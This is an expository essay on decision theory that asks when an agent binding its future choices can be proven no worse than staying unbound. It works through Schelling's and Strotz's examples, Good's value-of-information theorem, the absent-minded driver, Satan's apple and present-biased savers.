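# When a self-binding commitment can be proven no worse than remaining unbound

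## What is being compared, and what “no worse” can mean

A commitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes its later choices or removes options from them. For example, university teachers who earn a salary for nine months of work can often choose to receive it over twelve. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist R. H. Strotz mentions that he took his own salary this way, although he could have used the interest. This kept him from spending the summer's money in the spring, but it also meant that he could not have reached that money if a good use for it had turned up in March. Strotz thought that this kind of drawback explains why people do not bind themselves more often. They are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they also give something up to keep options open.

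Whether an agent can prove beforehand that binding itself will leave it no worse off than staying free to decide later depends on which alternatives we compare and how we define “worse off”.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. By his account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory. Strotz, also writing in the mid-1950s, applied the idea to a person whose later self would otherwise depart from the plan.

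Binding itself may help an agent if its later choice would differ from the one it now wants, or if other parties treat a bound agent differently from a free one. Two versions of a puzzle about commitment leave out these possibilities. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, points out that committing to an option looks redundant if the agent already prefers it and irrational if the agent prefers something else. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) raises a similar worry about giving up options, since an agent that keeps them can always ignore the bad ones.

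### Terms

An unbound agent decides at each point by its own decision rule, with every option still open. It may have a plan and keep to it, but only its decision rule makes it do so. *Pre-Commitment*, Chris_Leong's entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, separates formal pre-commitment, such as handing over a deposit or rewriting one's source code, from “effective” pre-commitment, which is the fact that in a deterministic universe the agent was always going to do what it does. Only the formal kind counts as a commitment for the theorems. If the effective kind counted too, every agent would be bound to everything it does, and there would be no unbound agent to compare with.

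A policy is a complete rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it as a function from observations to actions, and treats whatever the agent remembers as part of the observation. With two possible observations and the same two actions available after each, there are four policies. Two of them prescribe a fixed action whatever the agent observes. The other two make the action depend on the observation, and binding oneself to one of those is a contingent commitment. The deterrent threats that Schelling analysed are contingent commitments. If the other side does what the threatener wants to prevent, he is bound to carry out an act that he would otherwise have no incentive to carry out.

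The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it observes anything relevant to the decision. Judging a commitment ex ante means evaluating it by the prior the agent holds when it commits.

An unbound agent still needs a rule for choosing. Under causal decision theory (CDT) it chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) it chooses the act that is the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the difference in two formulas:

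- CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d), obs]
- EDT maximises E[U | D = d, obs]

U is utility, D is the decision, and “obs” is what the agent has observed. The “do” means that we imagine setting the act from outside, so the act carries no information about what led to it. Both formulas condition on the observation.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, is a family of rules that choose the best policy according to the agent's prior and follow it whatever the agent observes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a close relative, functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses as if it fixed the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted.

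Games with several players also require the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*).

### Three comparisons

The claim that commitment is beneficial can mean at least three things, and Schelling's example of a house sale helps distinguish them. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. He makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Without the bet, he would gain $1,000 from buying at $19,000. With it, he would lose $4,000, so he would refuse that price, and a seller who has seen the bet knows this. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price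 and gains $4,000.

One comparison is between having the option to bind and lacking it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* observes that an agent that follows CDT will even pay to give itself fewer options. But although the buyer who can bet can also decline to, having the option is harmless only if nobody responds to its existence. Schelling lists the mandatory secret ballot among the devices that protect people from threats. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot bind himself to vote for a bully's candidate, which makes him safer.

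Another comparison is between binding to the best policy and staying unbound. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the main reason to expect binding to do well here. An agent that selects a whole policy can always act like one that decides after each observation, because acting that way is itself a policy, but an agent that decides only after observing cannot always act as if it had selected a policy. The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the binding device can hold the agent to any policy and that the agent can tell which policy is best.

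In practice, an agent usually faces a third comparison, between staying unbound and binding to the one policy on offer. No general guarantee is possible here, since that policy may be bad. Suppose the seller never hears of the buyer's bet and holds out for $18,000. The unbound buyer would have gained $2,000, while the bound buyer gains nothing. Schelling himself concludes that such a device needlessly gives up flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it.

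The agent may also misjudge the policy on offer. Soares and Fallenstein describe an extortionist who has read an agent's original program and can inflict a $150 million loss unless the agent pays $100 million. Before the extortionist decides whether to make the threat, the agent can install a patch that binds it to refuse. They hold that it should, because an extortionist who foresaw the patch would leave it alone. But an agent that follows CDT assumes it can't influence the extortionist's forecast, which is based on the old program. If it expects the threat to come anyway, being bound to refuse looks $50 million worse than being free to pay, and it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch. In other cases, CDT leads an agent to pay for the chance to bind itself.

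These comparisons are easy to confuse. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a forum post, recommends a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls the benefit tautological. That is close to true of the best policy, judged by the prior, but it does not follow for any particular policy that someone writes down and signs. The post also leaves open exactly what the general commitment covers.

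### Two inequalities

Write V(bound) for the value of binding and V(unbound) for the value of staying unbound, by whatever standard one has chosen. Two claims are then available:

- binding is no worse: V(bound) ≥ V(unbound)
- staying unbound is no worse: V(unbound) ≥ V(bound)

Someone who wants to know whether a commitment is safe to make needs a proof that binding is no worse than staying unbound. Someone who has built an agent and wants to know whether it will leave its own design alone needs a proof that staying unbound is no worse than binding, because then the agent has nothing to gain by binding itself. A proof of one claim does not support the other.

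Where both hold, the two values are equal, so commitment neither helps nor harms. Strotz described a person like this, who discounts all future dates at a constant rate and therefore has consistent preferences over time. Such a person never finds precommitment attractive.

Advocates of updateless rules make a similar claim for their agents. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents that follow FDT don't need binding precommitments. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act can achieve the same outcomes without ever having the chance to precommit. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Staying unbound is therefore no worse for this agent, but the theorem assumes fairness, meaning that two policies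 that lead to the same outward behaviour must have the same expected utility, however the agent comes to behave that way.

The house sale does not meet that assumption, because the seller can see the certified bet but not the buyer's policy. A buyer who has privately resolved never to go above $16,000 may behave exactly like one who has made the bet, yet the seller will probably quote him a higher price. Binding can be strictly better in such an environment, and no decision rule the buyer adopts can make up for the missing certificate.

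### Five standards of proof

“No worse” has no single meaning in this literature. Theorems about commitment rely on at least five standards.

1. Ex ante expected utility: binding is no worse if its expected utility, by the prior at the time of the commitment, is at least that of staying unbound.
2. Statewise dominance: binding must do at least as well in every possible state of the world, so that no turn of events leaves the agent wishing it had stayed free.
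3. Comparison of sets of equilibrium payoffs: a game may have many Nash equilibria, and then “what the player gets” is a set of numbers. One has to compare the worst with the worst, or the best with the best, or show that everything in one set is at least as good as everything in the other.
4. Improvement under every way of playing that fits stated assumptions: the proof makes no forecast of which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Safe Pareto improvements, changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as the default play would have, belong under this heading.
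5. Derivation inside the agent's own proof system: the agent may take the step only if it can itself prove, from its own axioms, that the step meets some criterion. A true inequality that it cannot derive is of no use to it. Most early work on self-modifying agents studied agents of this kind, as Demski and colleagues recount.

When the payoff in each state does not depend on the prior, statewise dominance is equivalent to having at least as high an expected utility under every prior. If binding does at least as well in every state, it does at least as well on average under any prior. The converse holds because a prior can put all its weight on one state. An expected-utility guarantee that does not rely on a particular prior therefore requires statewise dominance.

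Even the expected-utility standard is ambiguous. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that EDT and CDT can assign different ex ante values to the same policy, and that CDT's value can depend on the time from which the policy is evaluated. The example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor examines the agent's genes and puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand behind. CDT recommends taking both boxes when the policy is evaluated from any time after birth, because the genes are already settled. It recommends leaving the thousand if one imagines choosing before birth, with the power to set those genes. A theorem about ex ante expected utility therefore needs to specify which decision theory is used to calculate the expectation, and from what time.

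### A toy case

Suppose a shopkeeper can sign a binding order with a supplier who charges less to customers who cannot back out. Demand is equally likely to turn out high or low.

| | High demand | Low demand | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Unbound | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Binding has the higher ex ante expected utility, 4 against 3, but this result depends on the prior. If p is the probability of high demand, binding is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p, which is at least 3 exactly when p is at least one quarter. A shopkeeper who thinks high demand is less likely than that should not sign.

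Neither binding nor staying unbound is statewise no worse than the other. When demand is low, the shopkeeper gets 2 if bound and 3 if unbound, and when demand is high, 6 if bound and 3 if unbound. This cannot happen with expected utility, which gives each option a single number, so at least one option must be no worse than the other. Refuting the statewise claim that binding is no worse therefore does not show that the agent should stay unbound.

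The figure of 4 applies only to this contract. A contract that paid 4 and 1 would have an expected payoff of 2.5, and signing it would be a mistake. A shopkeeper who may sign either contract or neither can count on 4, so the option to bind herself is worth 1 to her, provided the supplier does not raise his ordinary prices when he learns she has it.

A contingent commitment could do better. If the order lapsed when demand was low, and the supplier gave the same discount anyway, the payoffs would be 6 and 3. The expected payoff would rise to 4.5, and binding would do at least as well as remaining unbound in both states. But the supplier may be giving the discount because the order does not lapse.

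The gap between the two standards can be far wider than one unit. The forum post on “commitment theory” retells a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill in which an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box means some hours of cleaning. The left-hand box contains a bomb if a predictor expected the agent to choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left, and is otherwise empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. An agent that binds itself to the left-hand box almost certainly avoids the cleaning, but if the predictor errs, it burns to death. If the agent assigns a finite value to its life, the binding is worthwhile in expectation when the error rate is small enough, but it is not statewise dominant at any error rate above zero.

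The 6 in the shopkeeper's table also depends on an unstated assumption that the supplier responds to the binding. If the supplier charged everyone the same, an unbound shopkeeper with unchanged aims could place the same order and expect at least 4, so the bound row could not beat the unbound one.

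## The basic proof for a single decision-maker

An agent must choose between a safe act, which pays 5, and a risky act, which pays 10 in a good state of the world and −4 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely, and the agent will learn which one it is in before it acts. It has four policies:

| Policy | Good state | Bad state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
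| Always risky | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Risky if good, safe if bad | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Safe if good, risky if bad | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |

If the agent stays unbound, it looks and then takes the better act, so it follows "risky if good, safe if bad" and expects 7.5. If it could bind itself to any of the four policies, it would choose the same one and also expect 7.5. If it could bind itself only to an act, it would pick the safe one and get 5.

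### Binding to the best policy

Let Π be the set of policies to which the agent can bind itself, and let EU(π) be the expected utility of following policy π, judged by the agent's prior. Let u be the policy that the agent would in fact follow if it stayed unbound, whether or not it planned to. If u belongs to Π, then

max EU(π) over all π in Π ≥ EU(u)

because the largest number in a set is at least as large as any other number in it. If binding is also free, and if results depend only on the policy, then the left side is V(bound) and the right side is V(unbound). Binding to the best policy is therefore no worse than staying unbound, and it is strictly better whenever u is not itself optimal.

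The proof assumes nothing about how the unbound agent makes its choices, so the inequality holds even if the agent is forgetful, easily tempted or bad at arithmetic. The only difficulty is establishing the premises, each of which can fail.

- The device must be able to hold the agent to u. If the agent in the table can bind itself only to an act, u is not on offer and binding costs it 2.5. The same problem arises when the agent has not thought of every situation it might meet, so that it cannot write u down.
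- Binding must be free. If a lawyer charges 1 to draw up the contract for "risky if good, safe if bad", the bound agent gets 6.5 and would have had 7.5 without the lawyer.
- Results must depend only on the policy. Someone who visits a sick friend under a contract behaves just like someone who visits freely, but the friend may value only the free visit.
- One prior and one utility function must serve for the whole comparison. A dieter who locks the kitchen on Monday does well by Monday's preferences and perhaps badly by Friday's.
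- A best policy must exist, and the agent must pick it. An agent that confuses the two states and signs up to "safe if good, risky if bad" gets 0.5.

The agent does not have to know u. If it thinks it might follow any of several policies in Π when left free, the value of staying unbound is an average of their values, which cannot exceed the value of the best policy in Π. This step requires that the policy it ends up following be independent of the state. If the agent would respond to a clue that no policy in Π uses, its unbound behaviour is not in Π, and the argument does not apply.

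### Deciding step by step

The opposite inequality also holds for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, keeps the same utility function, remembers what it knew, and affects the world only through the causal effects of its acts.

Take a single observation with possible results E₁, …, Eₜ. A policy π assigns an act π(Eₖ) to each result, and its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) · Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | Eₖ) · U(π(Eₖ), Sᵢ)

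where the Sᵢ are the states of the world. The act π(Eₖ) appears in only one term of the outer sum. To find the best policy we can therefore take each possible result separately and choose the act that makes its inner sum largest. An unbound agent that has just observed Eₖ solves this same problem, since it now believes P(Sᵢ | Eₖ) and still has the utility function U. Its choices add up to a policy with the highest possible expected utility, so V(unbound) ≥ V(bound).

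If there are several decisions, we start with the last. The unbound agent chooses as well as possible there, whatever has happened before, by the argument just given. We can then replace each possible last decision with the value it will yield, which makes the decision before it the last one. We repeat this until we reach the start. The method works only if there is a last decision.

The formula depends on each condition. Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities P(Sᵢ | Eₖ), and an agent that updates in some other way will maximise the wrong sum. If the agent's preferences change, its later self will maximise a sum with a different U. If a predictor sets up the world according to the agent's policy, changing one act can change the probabilities in every term, so we can no longer treat the terms separately. Memory lets the agent choose a separate act for each situation when it arises.

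Economists state the result in terms of time consistency. A strategy is time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where switching to another strategy for the remaining decisions would raise its expected payoff. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes it as well known that, with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. The paper proves that this equivalence also holds for some agents who forget, such as one that forgets only its own earlier move.

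Even that agent can go wrong if at each point it controls only its present move. In one of their examples, it moves left or right twice, and going right both times is best. But if it expects its later self to go left, it does best to go left now, and the later self, which cannot remember, reasons the same way about the earlier one. The agent could therefore go left both times, and binding itself to go right both times would be strictly better.

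When all the conditions hold, both inequalities hold too, so the agent gains nothing by binding itself, even to the best policy.

### Free information and fixed acts

If the same conditions hold, binding to a fixed act before an observation is never better than waiting for the observation. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good wanted to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less.

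Write EU(a | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act a after result Eₖ. Then:

- the best fixed act is worth maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(a | Eₖ)
- waiting is worth Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ)

Let a* be the best fixed act. After each result Eₖ, a* is worth at most as much as the best act for that result. Multiplying each inequality by P(Eₖ) and summing shows that waiting is at least as good as a*. The two are equal only if a single act is optimal after every result with positive probability.

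In the opening example, the best fixed act yields 5 and waiting yields 7.5, so the agent should accept up to 2.5 less in every state rather than commit to an act in advance. But the theorem is no reason to avoid the contingent commitment "risky if good, safe if bad", which uses the same information as waiting and also yields 7.5.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that L. J. Savage proved the result in 1954 and Frank Ramsey proved it in an unpublished note, and finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, generalises the result to agents who update on uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible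 existing theories of how such agents should choose.

Precise Bayesian agents can also do worse by looking first. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only while she does not know who the villain is. If she reads a plot summary before choosing, she will choose the biography. The summary makes her choice better informed, but it also makes the novel less valuable to her. Good's proof assumes that the observation leaves the value of each act in each state unchanged.

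In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist puts $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either. An onlooker then slips the agent a note naming the box with the dollar, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is true. If the agent ignores the note, it can expect the full dollar, but if it reads the note, it will follow it and expect only 90 cents. The proof fails here because it treats the uninformed choice as unrelated to where the money is, when the psychologist placed the money by predicting that choice.

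### What survives under causal decision theory

Cases like this one are awkward for an agent that follows CDT because its choices can be evidence about facts they do not cause. A plan may look best to the agent only while it expects not to carry it out. In Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a plan is eligible only if it has the highest causal expected utility on the assumption that the agent will choose it. Philosophers call such a plan ratifiable.

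Schwarz proves a lemma about finite sequences of choices during which the agent receives no relevant information about the world. If the plan A₁…Aₙ is ratifiable, then at any later point i, on the assumption that the agent follows the plan, its continuation Aᵢ…Aₙ has at least as high a causal expected utility as any alternative continuation Bᵢ…Bₙ.

The proof needs two assumptions about what follows in CDT from supposing that the agent performs an act. First, supposing a later act never changes earlier ones. Second, if something is already certain under a supposition, adding it to the supposition makes no difference.

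Since the whole plan is ratifiable, it is at least as good as every plan that begins with the same acts A₁…Aᵢ₋₁ and then continues with Bᵢ…Bₙ. The agent is certain that it has performed A₁…Aᵢ₋₁, and by the first assumption it remains certain when it supposes Bᵢ…Bₙ. By the second assumption, supposing Bᵢ…Bₙ alone gives the same probabilities as supposing the whole plan A₁…Aᵢ₋₁Bᵢ…Bₙ. The rest of the original plan is therefore at least as good as every alternative continuation Bᵢ…Bₙ, which completes the proof.

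If CDT permits an agent to choose any ratifiable plan, then an agent that has started such a plan is always permitted to continue it, and continuing is rational without a binding device. The lemma does not guarantee that the agent will continue, because another continuation may also be ratifiable.

Many causal decision theorists would want to add that an agent with several ratifiable options should choose the best of them. Schwarz shows that with this addition, binding can do harm. In his example a predictor puts $100 into an opaque box if she foresees that the agent will take only that box. A transparent box beside it is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees the choice infallibly but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she correctly foresaw how many boxes it took. A bet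 that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. In dollars, with averages for the coin, the plans pay:

| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |
| Coin, bet she was right | 75 | −25 |
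| Coin, bet she was wrong | 125 | 25 |

If the agent makes the two choices separately, it can settle on taking one box and then bet that the predictor was right, which brings it $125. If it chooses a whole plan at the start, it cannot settle on this combination. Once it expects to take one box, it is sure that the box is full, so taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would pay $175. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. The box is then as likely to be empty as full, so the agent expects $75. Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later choices should not do so here.

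The basic inequality still holds in this example, because "one box, bet she was right" is among the available plans and brings $125 to an agent that follows it. An agent following CDT does not pick the plan that brings the most to an agent that follows it. By its own standard, which holds the contents of the box fixed, it does not lose by binding, because the coin plan and the one-box plan both average $125 if the box is full, and the coin plan is better by $100 if the box is empty.

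The opposite can also happen. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Let x be the agent's credence that it will keep its first box. Keeping is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60, so CDT recommends swapping whatever x is. The agent ends up with an empty box and is $60 poorer than if it had bound itself to keep its first box, which would also have been empty.

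Schwarz replies that no definite plan in Gallow's case is ratifiable to begin with, so the agent should stay undecided or randomise. If it randomises and sees the result, it has learned something new, so the lemma does not apply. This saves the lemma, but an agent that swaps still loses the $60, and Schwarz admits that the case is worrying.

### The absent-minded driver

Without memory, even a lone agent that faces no predictor may have reason to bind itself. The best-known example also comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver is planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

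His policy can only be a single probability p of continuing, which applies at both exits. It is worth

EU(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he cannot randomise, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1.

Now suppose that he is following p = 2/3 and sees an exit. On repeated trips he would reach the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so it seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

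3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

The best choice is p = 1/3, which has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. His preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he always knew he would reach an exit. Yet he now wants to change his plan, and a driver who made this change at every exit would average only 1 per trip.

The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, because that plan is optimal given the beliefs it produces. Judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so binding himself to p = 2/3 would gain him about 0.15. The step-by-step proof fails because he cannot choose his action separately at each exit.

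Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any paradox or inconsistency. They hold that a driver at one exit can choose only what he does there and must take his behavior at the other exit as given. If he continues with probability p = 2/3 at the other exit, then exiting now is worth 2/5 · 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1, which is also 8/5, since he can expect 2 if he continues from the first exit. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from p = 2/3, and binding would add nothing.

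Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this assumption plausible but not compelling in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the commentators. They ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when identical circumstances will bring him to the same thought again. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents with the same interests. That game has an additional equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, which no plan open to the driver can achieve.

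In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) argue that when the driver sees an exit, he learns that he has not already turned off into the disastrous area. They conclude that after updating on this, he should continue with probability of about 0.53, a policy worth about 1.28 when judged from the bar. They still recommend 2/3 for a driver who must fix his policy before leaving and cannot revise it.

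The disagreement about what an unbound driver should do is therefore also about whether he needs to bind himself, but it does not affect the basic inequality. No value of p gives an expected payoff above 4/3, so a driver who can fix p in the bar does at least as well as he would by deciding at the exits.

### Satan's apple

With infinitely many choices, there may be no best policy to bind oneself to. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and then about eating as much apple as possible.

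Suppose that piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion is worth −10. If Eve binds herself to take only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ. She can always do better by adding one more piece, but if she takes them all, she gets −9. No policy is best, so the maximum in the basic inequality does not exist.

A weaker guarantee still holds. For every policy that Eve might follow unbound, some commitment is at least as good, because she can bind herself to that same policy. But no single commitment is at least as good as every policy she might have followed. For example, if she binds herself to the first ten pieces, she does slightly worse than if she had freely taken the first twenty.

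Her choices when unbound depend on how she thinks they affect one another. Suppose she decides about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour, and she is certain that no present choice influences any later one. Then she should take each piece. If she takes finitely many others, one more gives her extra apple without a penalty, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the apple. So she takes every piece and loses the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million pieces does not help, because the same reasoning applies to the next piece. The backward proof does not apply either, because there is no last piece from which to start.

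Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is fully rational in this case. They attribute her misfortune to her inability to bind herself, which they do not count as a defect of rationality. They compare her to an infinite team of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might disagree, since an advisor who thinks the others resemble him can treat his own refusal as evidence that they will refuse too.

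In this defence, Arntzenius and colleagues do not hold a disaster against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds the worry that a series of trades could exploit agents in Eve's position even though their preferences show no obvious defect.

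Either way, Eve would benefit from a binding device only if it were almost perfectly reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that tiny lapses are enough to ruin her. If she still has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each remaining piece after binding herself, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

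## Agents whose preferences change over time

The proof that a lone agent can safely decide step by step assumed that its utility function stays the same. Many people don't meet this condition because they give extra weight to the present, which economists call present bias. For example, a student might give full weight to today's gains and losses and half weight to all later ones. Writing an application tomorrow would lower her utility by 6 that day and raise it by 8 the day after. Today she values writing it at 0.5 · (−6) + 0.5 · 8 = +1. Tomorrow the loss will be immediate, so she will value it at −6 + 0.5 · 8 = −2.

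If she stays unbound, she will not write it, and she gets 0. If she binds herself, she will write it. Binding is better by 1 under today's ranking and worse by 2 under tomorrow's, so each of the two inequalities holds under one ranking and fails under the other.

Her preference reverses overnight even though she has learned nothing new. Strotz traced such reversals to weights that depend on how far away a date is. If each day of delay multiplied value by the same factor k, the plan would be worth k(−6 + 8k) today and −6 + 8k tomorrow. These values always have the same sign, so she would not change her mind. He proved that, among weights that depend only on distance, only constant-rate weights ensure that later selves always confirm earlier plans.

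Today's self would pay up to 1 now for a binding device, or promise to pay up to 2 tomorrow. The device could be a penalty for not writing the application. The penalty must exceed 2 if it is due tomorrow, or 4 if it is due the day after, because tomorrow's self would give it only half weight.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

Suppose the student must also pay a registration fee of 0.5 today to apply. Her choice depends on which of Strotz's three types she is.

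- A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now and does not foresee that she will abandon it. She pays the fee, expecting a net gain of 0.5, then skips the application and ends up with −0.5.
- A sophisticated agent chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. She foresees that she would not apply, so she keeps the fee and gets 0.
- A committed agent pays the fee, binds herself to apply, and gets +0.5 by today's ranking.

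If no new information will arrive, free binding is never worse for a sophisticated agent than remaining unbound, judged by her current preferences. She could bind herself to any plan her later selves would follow, so the basic inequality applies with today's utility function. The two options are equally good exactly when her later selves would follow one of the best plans anyway. The same proof applies to a naive agent, because she could also have bound herself to whatever she ends up doing.

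A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, and this is consistent with the proof. Suppose someone with the same bias owns a bottle of wine that would be worth 5 to drink today, 8 tomorrow, 12 the day after and 20 on the last day. A naive owner plans to wait for the 20, but she drinks the wine on the third day, because 12 now beats half of 20. A sophisticated owner foresees that she would drink it on the third day if she still had it. She also foresees that she wouldn't wait that long, because tomorrow 8 would beat half of 12. So she drinks it today, because 5 beats half of 8. Valued from today, with later drinking counted at half, the naive owner gets 6, the sophisticated owner gets 5, and an owner who can lock the cellar until the last day gets 10.

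People rarely bind themselves, which is odd if binding is so valuable. As evidence, Noor (2005), in *Commitment and Self-Control*, cites American retirement accounts with penalties for early withdrawal. Contributions fell by 62% after a 1986 reform removed the tax benefits for people on higher incomes, although the penalties stayed the same. Strotz attributed the rarity to uncertainty. Noor suggests that tomorrow's temptation can also be tempting today: a smoker may want to keep the chance to smoke tomorrow, so giving it up already takes self-control. The proof does not apply when binding itself takes effort. Andreou adds that a procrastinator may put off finding a commitment device.

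### Whose ranking counts

Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so that comparing the interests of today's self and tomorrow's is like comparing the interests of different people. He imagined a family of brothers in which the oldest decides how to share the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies. The current oldest may want to put the estate into an irrevocable trust, but his preference has no obvious authority over the next brother's.

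Today's ranking can be a poor guide. The student could borrow to buy a pleasure worth 4 today and repay 6 tomorrow. This loan is a commitment, since the lender relies on her being unable to default. Her bias makes the repayment count as only 3 today, so she values the loan at 4 − 3 = +1. Without discounting, its value is 4 − 6 = −2.

Strotz tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates involved is close. Today's self passes this test for the application, because its cost and benefit both lie in the future and she gives them the same weight, but she fails it for the loan.

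Sometimes every self prefers to be bound, so we do not have to choose between them. Suppose the student could write one such application every day for a week, each lowering her utility by 6 that day and raising it by 8 the next. Unbound, she writes none. If she is bound to write all seven, the first day's self loses 2 on her own application and gains 1 on each of the other six, a net gain of 4. Each later self also receives 8 from the previous day's work, so she gains at least 6 overall. Yet each self would gain another 2 if she alone were excused. Andreou calls cases with this structure intrapersonal prisoner's dilemmas, and gives saving for retirement as an example.

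### Commitment against flexibility in saving

Unlike the student, who knew what the application would cost, a saver does not know how badly she will need money next year, so a plan that fixes her spending now may be a bad one. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this problem in a model with two periods of consumption, c and k. The saver has wealth y and earns no interest, so c + k ≤ y. Before the first period she learns her need θ, which averages 1 and which nobody else can observe. Her utility functions for c and k, U and W, are increasing and concave.

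- the later self, who knows θ, maximises θU(c) + βW(k)
- today's self wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k)

Both selves agree about the need, but the later self gives the second period a weight of only β. Today's self can remove any combinations of c and k, and the later self chooses from what is left. Because today's self can also choose to remove nothing, the best device is no worse than none by her ranking.

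Let wealth be 100 and β = 0.5, let U and W both be the natural logarithm, and let the need be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The last column gives the extra wealth that would be as good for today's self as having the device.

| Device | Saved if need is low | Saved if need is high | Worth to today's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | – |
| Save exactly 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.1% |
| Save at least 40 | 50 | 40 | 3.4% |
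| Save either 37.5 or 62.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 5.4% |
| Contract that depends on the need | 66.7 | 40 | 5.7% |

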